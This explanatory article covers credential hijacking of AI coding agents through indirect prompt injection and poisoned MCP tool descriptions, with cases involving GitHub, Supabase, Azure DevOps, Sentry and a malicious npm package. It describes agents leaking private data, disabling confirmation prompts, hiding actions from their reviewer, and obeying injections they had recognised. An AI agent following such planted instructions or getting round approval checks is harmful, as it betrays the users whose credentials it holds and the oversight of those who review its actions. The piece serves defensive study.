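# Hijacking of agent credentials through prompt injection and poisoned tools

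## Agents, credentials and injected instructions

Hijacking of agent credentials is an attack in which an outsider exploits an AI agent's access rights for their own purposes. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a code host or a database. Coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor read files, run commands, browse the web and change code, often with little supervision. To do this on a protected system, an agent needs a credential, which is a secret such as a token, key or login session that proves identity and grants access rights.

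The attacker usually starts with no such rights. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, describes a "content injector", who can post a comment or publish a web page but cannot get into private systems, and a "tool publisher", who can also offer tools or extensions for agents to use. Neither needs to break into the victim's computer, because the agent already has access to it.

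### A small project and its parts

Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, sell a service built on Tidemark, a free library for computing tide tables. They keep both on GitHub, a widely used code host, in separate repositories. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Tidemark's is public, while the paid service, with its customer code, is in a private repository that only Ana and Ben can open.

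Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a post that reports a bug or suggests an improvement, on the public repository. A stranger who wants to change the code makes a personal copy, edits it and submits a pull request, which asks the owners to merge the edits into the original. The stranger lacks write access, which is the right to change something, whether by committing code, publishing a release or deleting data. Tidemark therefore stays the same until Ana or Ben merges the edits, but the text of the pull request is visible before then. Issues and pull requests are untrusted text, meaning text that outsiders can write and an agent may read.

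When a new version is ready, Ana publishes a release, which other people's computers download, often automatically. A workflow assembles the release. Workflows are automated jobs started by events such as a new issue or a merged change. Tidemark has one workflow that runs tests and another that builds the package and uploads it. Together they form its build pipeline, also called CI/CD. The upload job holds a publishing key, which is a production credential because it gives access to a channel that real users depend on.

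### Where the agent's rights come from

Ana now wants an agent to sort incoming issues. The most visible way to give it access is to put a token in a settings file. She creates a personal access token on GitHub, a long string that stands in for a password, and pastes it into the configuration of the agent or one of its tools.

The agent may not need its own token, though. If it runs on Ana's laptop under her account, its commands can use her existing login. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that Git, the program that exchanges code with the site, can hold a credential in memory or read it from a plain text file before every request. Developers also commonly keep cloud and database keys in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts, so an agent started from Ana's terminal can inherit whatever is stored there.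 An agent can also run unattended inside a workflow. GitHub provides workflows with a built-in token, and the person who sets up the job can give it other stored secrets.

Of these credentials, the token in the settings file most clearly requires Ana to decide what the agent may do. Her login and environment variables carry rights that she chose for her own use.

A token's scope sets what its holder may do, and where. A token never grants more than its owner's rights, but it can grant nearly all of them. The scopes below come from GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented project.

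| Scope | What it allows | Consequence for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| public_repo | Reading and writing code in public repositories | The library is open to change |
| repo | Reading and writing code in public and private repositories, plus control over collaborators and other settings | The library and the paid service are both open to change |
| workflow | Adding and changing workflow files | The automated jobs are open to change |
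| write:packages | Publishing to GitHub's package registry | New versions can go out there |
| delete_repo | Deleting repositories that the owner administers | Either repository can disappear |

The list has no entry for reading private code without changing it. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* confirms that an OAuth app, a program that a user authorises to act on the site, cannot get read-only access to source code. An agent connected in this way to study the paid service's code therefore also gets permission to change it.

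Ana can restrict one of GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens to a single repository and set read and write access separately for code, issues and other items. An older "classic" token reaches every repository that its owner can reach. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens but lists jobs they cannot do, including contributing to a public project where the user is not a member and working across several organisations at once. Some people therefore have a practical reason to hold broad tokens.

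Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task needs. An agent that sorts Tidemark's issues needs permission to read and label issues in one repository. The blast radius is everything that can be read, changed or destroyed once the agent is hijacked. If Ana gives the agent a classic token with the repo scope, the blast radius includes the private customer code. It may also extend beyond the token's own permissions. If a merge into Tidemark automatically starts the upload job, an agent whose token has no publishing right can still trigger publication.

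### One stream of text

Ana asks the agent to go through the new issues and fix whatever looks easy. The application that runs the agent gives the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, Ana's request, descriptions of the available tools and, as the agent fetches them, the issues. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all of this becomes one sequence of tokens (here, the word fragments a model processes, not access tokens), and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. If an issue contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though Ana had written it.

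In indirect prompt injection, an agent reads material containing planted instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users write prompts that get a model to break its maker's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and may have typed nothing unusual.

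The term "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters part of a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Engineers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from the command so that the database never runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against expecting the same cure for language models. In its example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it lacks the internal distinction between commands and data that a database can enforce.

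Developers can label the CV as data, and they can train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in a document. David C regards both as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, which can reduce the risk of injection but not eliminate it. Injection doesn't always succeed, and measured success rates vary widely with the model and the attack. But a stranger who can file issues for free can try many times.

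### The Model Context Protocol

What a misled model can do depends on its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for reading and writing on GitHub. The MCP client is the application in which the agent runs. The official documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026) more strictly calls this application the "host" and reserves "client" for the component inside it that maintains the connection to one server.

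In a typical session, the client asks each connected server for its list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The application merges the lists into a single registry that the model can access. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the application passes the call to the right server, and the result is added to the conversation. A server can change its tools later, and an application that subscribes to notices of such changes then refreshes the registry, even in the middle of a conversation.

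Servers may run on Ana's machine or a company's. For remote servers, the protocol supports access tokens and API keys (secrets that identify a program to an online service), so the model often uses a credential through a server and doesn't need to see it.

Outsiders' text can enter this arrangement through a tool's results, when the tool fetches an issue or a web page, or through the tool's description, if an outsider wrote the tool. Shen and colleagues note that the description is free text that the protocol does not validate, and that the model relies on it to choose whether and when to use the tool. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the standard covers only the exchange of context, not what applications do with it. Any screening is therefore left to the application or to Ana.

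### Theft, misuse and poisoned tools

Accounts of these attacks often run together three events that call for different responses.

In credential theft, the attacker obtains a copy of the secret and no longer needs the agent. The attacker can use the copy from another computer until it expires or the owner revokes it. GitHub permits tokens that never expire, unless an organisation forbids them. Revoking the secret does not undo what the attacker has already done.

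An attacker can misuse a credential through the agent without stealing it. Ana's token stays in her settings file, but the injected text leads the agent to make a request with it, and GitHub receives a valid request from a valid account. Replacing the token doesn't fix this, because the agent will use the new one in the same way. Narrower permissions would help, as would having a person check the action first or separating the agent from the untrusted text.

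Tool poisoning means placing instructions for the agent in a tool's own description or definition. It is a way in, and it can lead either to theft or to misuse. Its reach differs from that of a planted issue, which does nothing until the agent happens to read it. A poisoned description can enter the model's context whenever the application loads that tool, even if Ana's request has nothing to do with it. She has to remove or repair the tool. (A tool can also contain plainly malicious code, but that is an older problem and needs no language model.)

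The taxonomy by Shen and colleagues sorts 38 threats to MCP systems by the kind of countermeasure each requires. It puts stolen tokens under identity and trust, privilege escalation under access control, and poisoned tool descriptions under manipulation of meaning, which supports treating the three as separate problems.

### The confused deputy

Misuse through an agent predates language models by several decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote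 the file and the billing information was lost.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's authority rather than to a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own right to the directory and the right of the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using legitimate rights that they lack themselves. Hardy's remedy was the "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

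Ana's agent fits the pattern because its authority comes from her token, while the request may come from an issue written by a stranger. The analogy is weaker when it comes to the remedy. Hardy's compiler could be rebuilt to keep its two authorities separate, since ordinary code handles a file name in a fixed way that can be inspected. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the confusion will sometimes happen. In the worst case, an attacker could then do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow, so the practical question is which tools and rights the agent has.

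### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

Willison's test for one common outcome, the theft of private data, is whether an agent has the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. An attacker can get an agent with all three to read something secret and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

The means of sending data out is the hardest part of the trifecta to spot. Data can leave in the address of a web request, an image that the application loads, or a link that the user clicks. On a code host, an agent can leak data through a pull request to a public repository, which anyone can read. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging users to combine tools from different sources, because individually reasonable choices can then complete the trifecta without anyone planning it. A single tool sometimes contains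 all three parts. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identified them in GitHub's official MCP server after researchers showed in May 2025 that it could leak private information. Their demonstration was a proof of concept rather than an attack on real victims.

The trifecta test would not flag the damage to Hardy's billing file, because nobody read the file and no data was sent out. The test covers data leaving a system but not destructive or lasting changes, an omission that Willison (2025) acknowledged that November in *Prompt injection*. If Ana gives the agent a token limited to the public repository and keeps every private file away from it, the trifecta is incomplete because there is no private data. A planted issue could still lead the agent to alter code that Tidemark's users will install. The instructions that an intruder inserted into Amazon's Q coding extension in July 2025 were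 also destructive, calling for deletion.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to close the gap by widening the third element to "change state or communicate externally". It recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and this wider power to act. Willison welcomed the change but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked untrusted input plus the power to change things as "safe" when the agent lacked sensitive access. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it is private. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, Ana's public library counts as sensitive, so her agent has all three properties. The rule then correctly bars it from working unsupervised,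 but only if she recognises that a repository anyone can read may still be dangerous to write to.

Attackers can also make changes that outlast the session. Besides stealing data, Maloyan and Namiot list inserting code, gaining higher privileges, causing disruption and keeping access among attackers' aims. They describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, which by default had write access to its own configuration. Text planted in an issue or a code comment could lead the agent to change its settings so that later tool calls ran without asking the user. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by requiring explicit user action before automatic approval takes effect.

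## The GitHub MCP demonstration of May 2025

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner (2025), researchers at the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated the leak that led Willison to apply the lethal trifecta to GitHub's own MCP server. They published it on 26 May 2025 in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They staged the attack on demo repositories, and every component except the model worked as its makers intended.

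### From a public issue to a public leak

The demo account had one public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal projects and information. Its owner used Anthropic's Claude Desktop as the MCP client and had connected GitHub's server to the account. The server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so the agent could open the private repositories as well as the game.

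An outsider opened a public issue on the game's repository. The issue was written to look like a friendly suggestion to give the project's author more recognition.

The owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The request did not mention the private repositories. The agent fetched the issues and followed the instructions in the planted one. It read material from the private repositories and added what it found to a new version of the game's readme, the file that introduces a project to visitors. Then it proposed the change in a pull request on the public repository.

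The pull request's contents became public as soon as the agent opened it, without anyone having to merge it. They included the names of private repositories (one was "Jupiter Star"), the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The outsider never obtained the owner's credential, so this was misuse rather than theft. The agent's write access also mattered, because the data got out through a pull request that the agent opened on a public repository. Few people would consider that a dangerous permission to give an agent.

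Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe a single successful run in one application and give no success rate, so their result shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. They report that a "relatively simplistic" injection worked against a model with extensive safety training. They also say many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss this attack, but don't name the detectors or give figures.

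### Why the researchers blame the architecture

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call the sequence a "toxic agent flow", in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful series of tool calls. Unlike tool poisoning, it doesn't require an altered tool. The owner had installed a genuine server from GitHub, and each tool worked as described.

That is why they locate the problem in the architecture of the agent system rather than in the server's code. An owner is allowed to read issues, read private files and open pull requests, and nothing in the agent's requests showed GitHub that a stranger's text had prompted them. Heise online also criticises MCP for weak authentication rules, but stronger rules would not have prevented this attack, since the agent was properly logged in as the owner.

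The two researchers say that the weakness affects any agent using the server, whichever model the agent runs on. They had tested only Claude Desktop, so in May 2025 they were inferring this from the design, but later demonstrations with other agents have supported it.

They also say that GitHub alone could not resolve the problem by patching its server. That is true if resolving it means making the model distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's. But a server can check who wrote each issue and withhold text or refuse calls on that basis, and GitHub later introduced both measures.

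### Narrower tokens and closer attention

If the owner had used a fine-grained token restricted to the game's repository, the agent would have had nothing private to read and the attack would have failed. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner accept this and recommend limiting an agent's access to the repositories it needs, but they say token permissions are often too rigid for the way people work.

Ana may work on Tidemark and the paid service in the same afternoon and want help with both. With a token that covers only Tidemark, the agent can't help with the paid service, but a token that covers both makes the leak possible again. She could keep the private code out of a stranger's reach by switching between two tokens, but that takes more effort than using one broad token for everything.

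The owner could also have stopped the attack by refusing the agent's request to read a private repository. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and an owner who had asked about issues in a game's public repository would have had good reason to refuse that one. However, the application also offers an "always allow" setting, which lets later calls run without confirmation. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that many users choose it and stop watching what the agent does, but they give no numbers.

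DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that the MCP specification calls for people to approve tool calls, but doubts that they can keep doing so. A confirmation protects the user only if the user checks all the details of the action. In the demonstration, the user would have had to read the full text of the proposed pull request, not just the notice that the agent wanted to open one. Working through a long list of issues may produce dozens of approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. When an agent runs unattended in a workflow, no one is there to approve its actions.

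So the objection is right about the incident, and heise online similarly concludes that the attack depends on some recklessness, though probably of a common kind. The narrow token is much the better of the two precautions because it still works when Ana is tired. Neither precaution contradicts the architectural diagnosis, because both leave the model as easy to mislead as before and remove something it could have misused.

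### One repository per session

To block the leak while keeping the broad token, Invariant proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program between the agent and its tools compares each call with the earlier ones and stops any call that concerns a different repository. Ana could still use the same token for the paid service and for Tidemark, but in separate sessions. In the Pac-Man demonstration, the agent had already read the public repository's issues, so the program would have blocked its first attempt to open a private one.

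This is a sensible rule for this kind of leak. It depends on what the agent has already done, which a token's fixed permissions can't take into account, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an injection. But it also forbids legitimate work across repositories. If Ana changes a function in Tidemark, she may well want the agent to update the paid service to match.

The rule also leaves gaps. A planted issue in Tidemark can still lead the agent to damage Tidemark, because that involves only one repository. The rule covers only calls that pass through the checking program, so an agent that also has a shell and Ana's saved Git login can use them to reach the private code. And if a private repository itself contains text from outsiders, such as customers' error reports, the rule doesn't separate the untrusted text from the private data.

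Invariant had a commercial interest in the proposal. It wrote the example rule for its product Guardrails, recommended its scanner MCP-scan for continuous monitoring, and ended the post with an invitation to contact the company. It also said that its own automated analyser found the GitHub vulnerability, so the demonstration also advertises the analyser. The published record of the session shows the leak step by step, so this commercial interest does not undermine that finding, but it is a reason for caution about the claim that such scanners are "crucial". DevClass also judges that tools of this kind are not a complete fix.

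### What GitHub changed

In August 2025, GitHub responded by making its remote MCP server, which GitHub hosts, scan the inputs of all tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as tokens. If the server detects one, it blocks the call by default and displays the reason. The user can usually override the block through a link. The feature is free and needs no special licence.

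The scan guards against credential theft, but it would not have stopped the leak that Invariant had demonstrated three months earlier. It can detect keys and tokens because they tend to have recognisable formats, but salaries, moving plans and the names of unannounced projects are ordinary prose. Private source code would usually pass too, unless it contained a key. GitHub acknowledges that the feature does not stop leaks of non-secret data, or leaks of any data through channels it doesn't scan.

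The same release added tools that let agents start workflow runs, follow their progress and read their logs. In a project like Tidemark, whose workflows publish releases, these tools give an agent more power than the ability to open a pull request does.

In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter to the server, on by default, that removes certain hidden content from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. This content includes invisible characters and parts of the formatting code that a browser doesn't display. The filter would not have affected the Pac-Man issue, which any visitor to the page could read.

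A second addition, "lockdown mode", addresses the original attack much more directly. When a user turns it on, the server withholds issues, comments and pull requests in public repositories if they were written by anyone without push access, meaning write access to the code. The outsider in Invariant's demonstration had no push access, so lockdown mode should have kept the planted issue from the agent. GitHub lists this kind of hijacking, through an issue that triggers an automated triage job, among the attacks the mode is meant to prevent.

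Agents are often used to read strangers' issues, which lockdown mode hides. Ana wanted help sorting reports from Tidemark's users, almost none of whom have push access, and in lockdown mode her agent would see only what she and Ben had written. DevClass raised this problem in 2025, when the mode was still a suggestion in the server's public issue list, and called the idea "interesting but crude". Lockdown mode suits an agent that works on the maintainers' own tasks and doesn't need to read anyone else's text.

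Lockdown mode, a filter meant to protect an agent's rights, later turned out to have a credential flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 when several people used the same running server. The server made its lockdown queries with the credentials of the first person to log in, and kept using them for everyone after that. The entry, published in June 2026, rates the flaw as medium, at 6.0 out of 10.

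The December release also lets users choose exactly which tools to load. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, and reports that loading three to ten common tools instead of the default sets cuts context use by roughly 60 to 90 per cent. Loading fewer tools also helps security. If Ana's agent only reads and labels issues, she can leave out the tool that opens pull requests, so an attacker who plants an issue has one less way to get data out.

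### Supabase: one database, one powerful role

Invariant's rule assumes that the private data and the untrusted text are in different places. In a mid-2025 demonstration by a team called General Analysis, they shared a database. The target was the MCP server of Supabase, a database company. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Customers write those tickets, and one ticket contains instructions for the agent.

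Supabase databases can use row-level security, which checks what each user may see, so that customers can open only their own tickets. But the agent connected through a role called service_role, which is exempt from those checks. It read private data that the customer had no right to see and wrote it into a text field that the customer could open, so no separate channel to the outside was necessary. In Willison's terms, one MCP server supplied all three parts of the trifecta.

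Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), published that September, disputes part of this. It says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and that the server does not "bypass" row-level security, which stays fully enforced. It also concedes that a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. The two accounts are compatible, because the database enforced its rules correctly but the agent held a credential that was exempt from them. This distinction matters for deciding whether Supabase had a bug to fix, but customers' data could leak either way.

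In the company's post, the author at first objected to the demonstration's setup, which no security team would have approved. The author then accepted that it was realistic, because many people who build software by instructing an AI work alone, have no security team and develop directly on the production database.

Supabase had already added controls, including a read-only mode and a limit to a single project, because most people worried that an agent would delete or alter their data. Limiting the agent to one project would not have helped against General Analysis's attack, since the tickets and the private data were in the same project. Read-only mode would have helped, because the agent had to write the private data to the database to leak it. Even so, Supabase regards prompt injection as the main concern in read-only mode too. An agent that can read every row may have another tool that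 can send data out. Supabase recommends read-only mode in its documentation, but the user has to turn it on.

The company also tried to make the model more resistant. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, tested this on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with using a language model to flag dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. The company ultimately advised against ever connecting an agent directly to production data, and recommended development copies or anonymised records instead. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack by keeping private data out of the agent's reach, but a development copy with invented records would not have contained the latest support tickets, which the developer needed.

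### Azure DevOps: borrowing a reviewer's rights

A July 2026 finding showed the same pattern in company software, with a more active kind of harm. Microsoft supplies an official MCP server for Azure DevOps, its platform for hosting code, running build pipelines and keeping internal documentation. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, reports that Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security hid instructions in the description of a pull request. According to the article, the server passed the text to the agent in full, but the web interface did not display it, so even a careful reviewer would have seen an ordinary description.

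The attacker could contribute to one project but had no rights in others. An agent reviewing a pull request acts with the reviewer's rights, and reviewers are often more senior and can open many projects. In the demonstration, the agent started a pipeline in a project closed to the attacker, read a confidential page there and posted its contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. The planted text also included an instruction to leave these actions out of the agent's summary to the reviewer. Rosales confirmed the sequence with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

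Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, likewise stresses that the agent reached sensitive data with a developer's own permissions. Those permissions also covered running pipelines, which can change a company's live systems. Deleting the revealing comment afterwards does not undo those changes.

Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Microsoft (2025) presents it as one of several layers, alongside detection tools and measures that limit the harm when an injection succeeds. In the Azure DevOps server, spotlighting covered the tools that return pipeline output and wiki pages, but not the one that returns pull request descriptions. Extending it to that tool is an obvious repair, but probably not a full one. Supabase used much the same idea when it put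 warnings around query results, and some injections still succeeded. When the finding became public on 21 July, Microsoft had acknowledged Manifold's report but had not released a fix.

Invariant's rule, applied to projects instead of repositories, would have worked well here, because the review concerned one project and the pipeline and confidential page belonged to other projects. *Invisible Ink* recommends much the same restriction, a token limited to the project under review. It also advises against loading the tools that run pipelines or read wikis, since a reviewing agent needs neither.

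### Sentry: a harmless key and a trusted tool

In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, described an attack it named "agentjacking". As in the GitHub case, text from an outsider arrives through a tool that the developer has good reason to trust, here Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that an outsider can submit a false error report, which Sentry's MCP server later returns to a developer's agent among the real ones. Tenet made the false reports look like Sentry's own repair advice. If a developer asked the agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent could run the outsider's code on the developer's computer with all of the developer's permissions.

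The outsider needs a key to submit an error report, but the key is public by design. A website has to report errors from its visitors' browsers, so the key is in the page's code. It permits nothing except sending reports, so judged by its scope, it is about as harmless as a credential can be. A false report wasted a few minutes when only people read the reports, but once an agent with a shell reads them, it can lead to cloud keys, private code and the build pipeline.

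Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and said it had confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets. Agents ran the planted code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. The firm also counted 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept false reports. This figure does not measure victims, because an attack succeeds only where a developer has connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. Tenet's claim that existing security products detect nothing malicious is too sweeping. Requiring approval for commands, or confining the agent to a computer with no valuable credentials, would interrupt the attack whether or not anything detected it.

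In this case, the agent makes one legitimate request to Sentry and the harm then occurs on the developer's own machine, so no rule about repositories applies.

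## Poisoned tool descriptions

The attacks through GitHub, Supabase, Azure DevOps and Sentry all used genuine tools that passed on text written by an outsider. In tool poisoning, outsiders write the tool's definition itself, so their instructions can reach the model before the agent fetches any issue, ticket or error report.

### How a description reaches the model

Suppose Ana's agent already uses GitHub's MCP server, and she connects a small third-party server that converts feet to metres. The application adds both servers' tool descriptions to the text the model reads. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), by Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace, examines the code of eleven frameworks (libraries for building agents). All eleven pass tool descriptions to the model unchanged, and none checks them for instructions, web addresses or unusual length.

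When Ana asks about a GitHub issue, the converter's description is still in the model's context. If that description includes a false rule about how to use GitHub's tools, the model may follow it. The converter never runs, so the session log contains only calls to GitHub.

Some applications don't load every tool definition at the start. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* explains that a developer can hold definitions back until Claude searches for them, with each search returning up to five tools by default. The main aim is to save space, since the definitions of 50 tools can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*. Holding definitions back also keeps the converter's description away from the model until a search matches it, but this protection is modest because the tool's publisher writes the text being searched.

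Ana will probably never read the description, because applications tend to show only a tool's name and perhaps a short summary. The Model Context Protocol standard recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use and show a tool's inputs before calling it, but its page on tools doesn't require them to display full descriptions. The page does require clients to distrust "annotations", a separate field about a tool's behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server, but it has no equivalent rule for descriptions.

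### Invariant's disclosure of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, introduced the term "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025, eight weeks before the company's GitHub demonstration. The notification reports two experiments with Cursor.

In the first, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read two private files and pass their contents as an extra input. One file held the settings for the user's MCP servers, which often include credentials. The other was an SSH key, which developers use to log in to other computers. The agent read both files and sent them, so the attack stole credentials rather than misusing them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the full input, so the user was approving what looked like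 simple addition.

In the second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected the agent to both the malicious server and a trusted server that sent email. The addition tool's description now contained a false rule about email, and the agent addressed every message to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. They call this "shadowing". The attacker never held the email credential, and the agent didn't have to call the addition tool.

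The notification also describes a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not require a check that the definition is still the one the user accepted. A server that was harmless when installed could later combine a rug pull with shadowing to redirect a trusted tool without appearing in the visible record of the agent's actions.

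In a worked example Microsoft published in June 2026, a finance team connects its agent to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details, approving it without a security review. A later update leaves the tool's name and summary unchanged but adds instructions to its description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the latest unpaid invoices and attaches a summary of them to its request. Each step is within the analyst's permissions. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but it identifies no victim and gives no count. Public evidence of real attacks through altered descriptions is therefore still thin.

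### Seven clients tested

Invariant had tested only Cursor, though it expected other clients to fail in the same way. In November 2025, three researchers at the New York Institute of Technology in Vancouver tested seven clients (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*). They ran a malicious server on an isolated computer, connected each client to it and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. Four poisoned tools were designed to make the agent read sensitive files, log the user's use of other tools, show a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script. The file-reading tool was nearly a copy of Invariant's.

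In the table, "safe" means the client or its model prevented the attack, "partial" means the attack worked with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" means the attack went through undetected.

| Client | Reading files | Logging tool use | Disguised link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
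| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor failed every test, including the file-reading attack that Invariant had published against it seven months earlier. Huang and colleagues rank Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, although Cline ran the remote script.

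Some of the labels are easy to misread. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so this result is weaker evidence about hidden instructions than the file-reading test. Claude Desktop's one "partial" means it refused to run the logging tool automatically but would do so if the user asked, so it barely counts as a failure. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they work in a terminal, where the poisoned tool could not create a disguised link.

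The study also checked six protections:

- **Validation of descriptions before registering a tool.** Cline and Gemini CLI did this partially, and the other five not at all.
- **Visible inputs.** Only Cline showed them prominently. Cursor and Langflow hid or cut off much of what the tool would receive.
- **Detection of injections.** Cline recognised suspicious patterns, Gemini CLI had partial detection and Claude Desktop relied on the model's training. The researchers found none in the other four.
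- **Warnings about risky actions.** Claude Desktop and Cline gave clear ones, Cursor gave none and the rest were inconsistent.
- **Sandboxing**, which confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the computer. The researchers judged this from documentation and did not test it. They could not confirm it for any client.
- **Logs that a user can inspect afterwards.** Only Cline kept full ones.

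The paper tested only four attacks, and it gives one verdict for each client and attack rather than a success rate over many attempts. The clients also ran different models. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor chose among several. A refusal could therefore come from the model rather than the client, and Huang and colleagues credit Sonnet 4.5 for the refusals to read files in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. The results describe versions from late 2025, so they are a poor guide to which of these products is safest now. The finding that there was no systematic check on descriptions is better supported, because later work on a different layer of software found the same thing.

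### Models differ more than frameworks

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli separated the model's influence from the framework's by running 18 models through 11 frameworks and one direct connection to a model, each with the same 45 poisoned-tool scenarios. They planted a fake secret for the agent to steal. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed tests.

Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. The exceptions came from design choices unrelated to poisoning. Pydantic AI, for instance, had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios in which the malicious server reused a trusted tool's name. Rates varied much more between models, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Sonnet 4.5, the model behind several of the refusals in the seven-client study, obeyed the poisoned descriptions in 14.5% of its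 tests, so refusals in a handful of attacks are weak evidence that a model is resistant.

The attacks counted as successful varied in harm. In 255 of the 2,113, the secret reached the researchers' receiving server. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which was designed to record the call but send nothing further. A real attacker would control that server, so the 255 confirmed thefts understate what could leak.

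The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging for their users, but the scenarios came from published techniques, so the models may have been trained on similar ones. Recognising an attack also did not always prevent a model from obeying it. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed in only ten tests, but in four of those it called the request a prompt injection and then carried it out.

### The postmark-mcp package

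In September 2025, a malicious MCP server was discovered outside a research setting. Postmark is a service companies use to send email from their software. A developer copied the code of its genuine MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious packages, found that the first fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

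Users had authorized the package to send email for them, so it didn't need to deceive the model. When an agent asked it to send a message, the package delivered the message and also sent out a copy, using code that the model never saw. This was a malicious tool rather than a poisoned description, and reading the description would not have revealed the copying. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos, so further credentials may have leaked through them.

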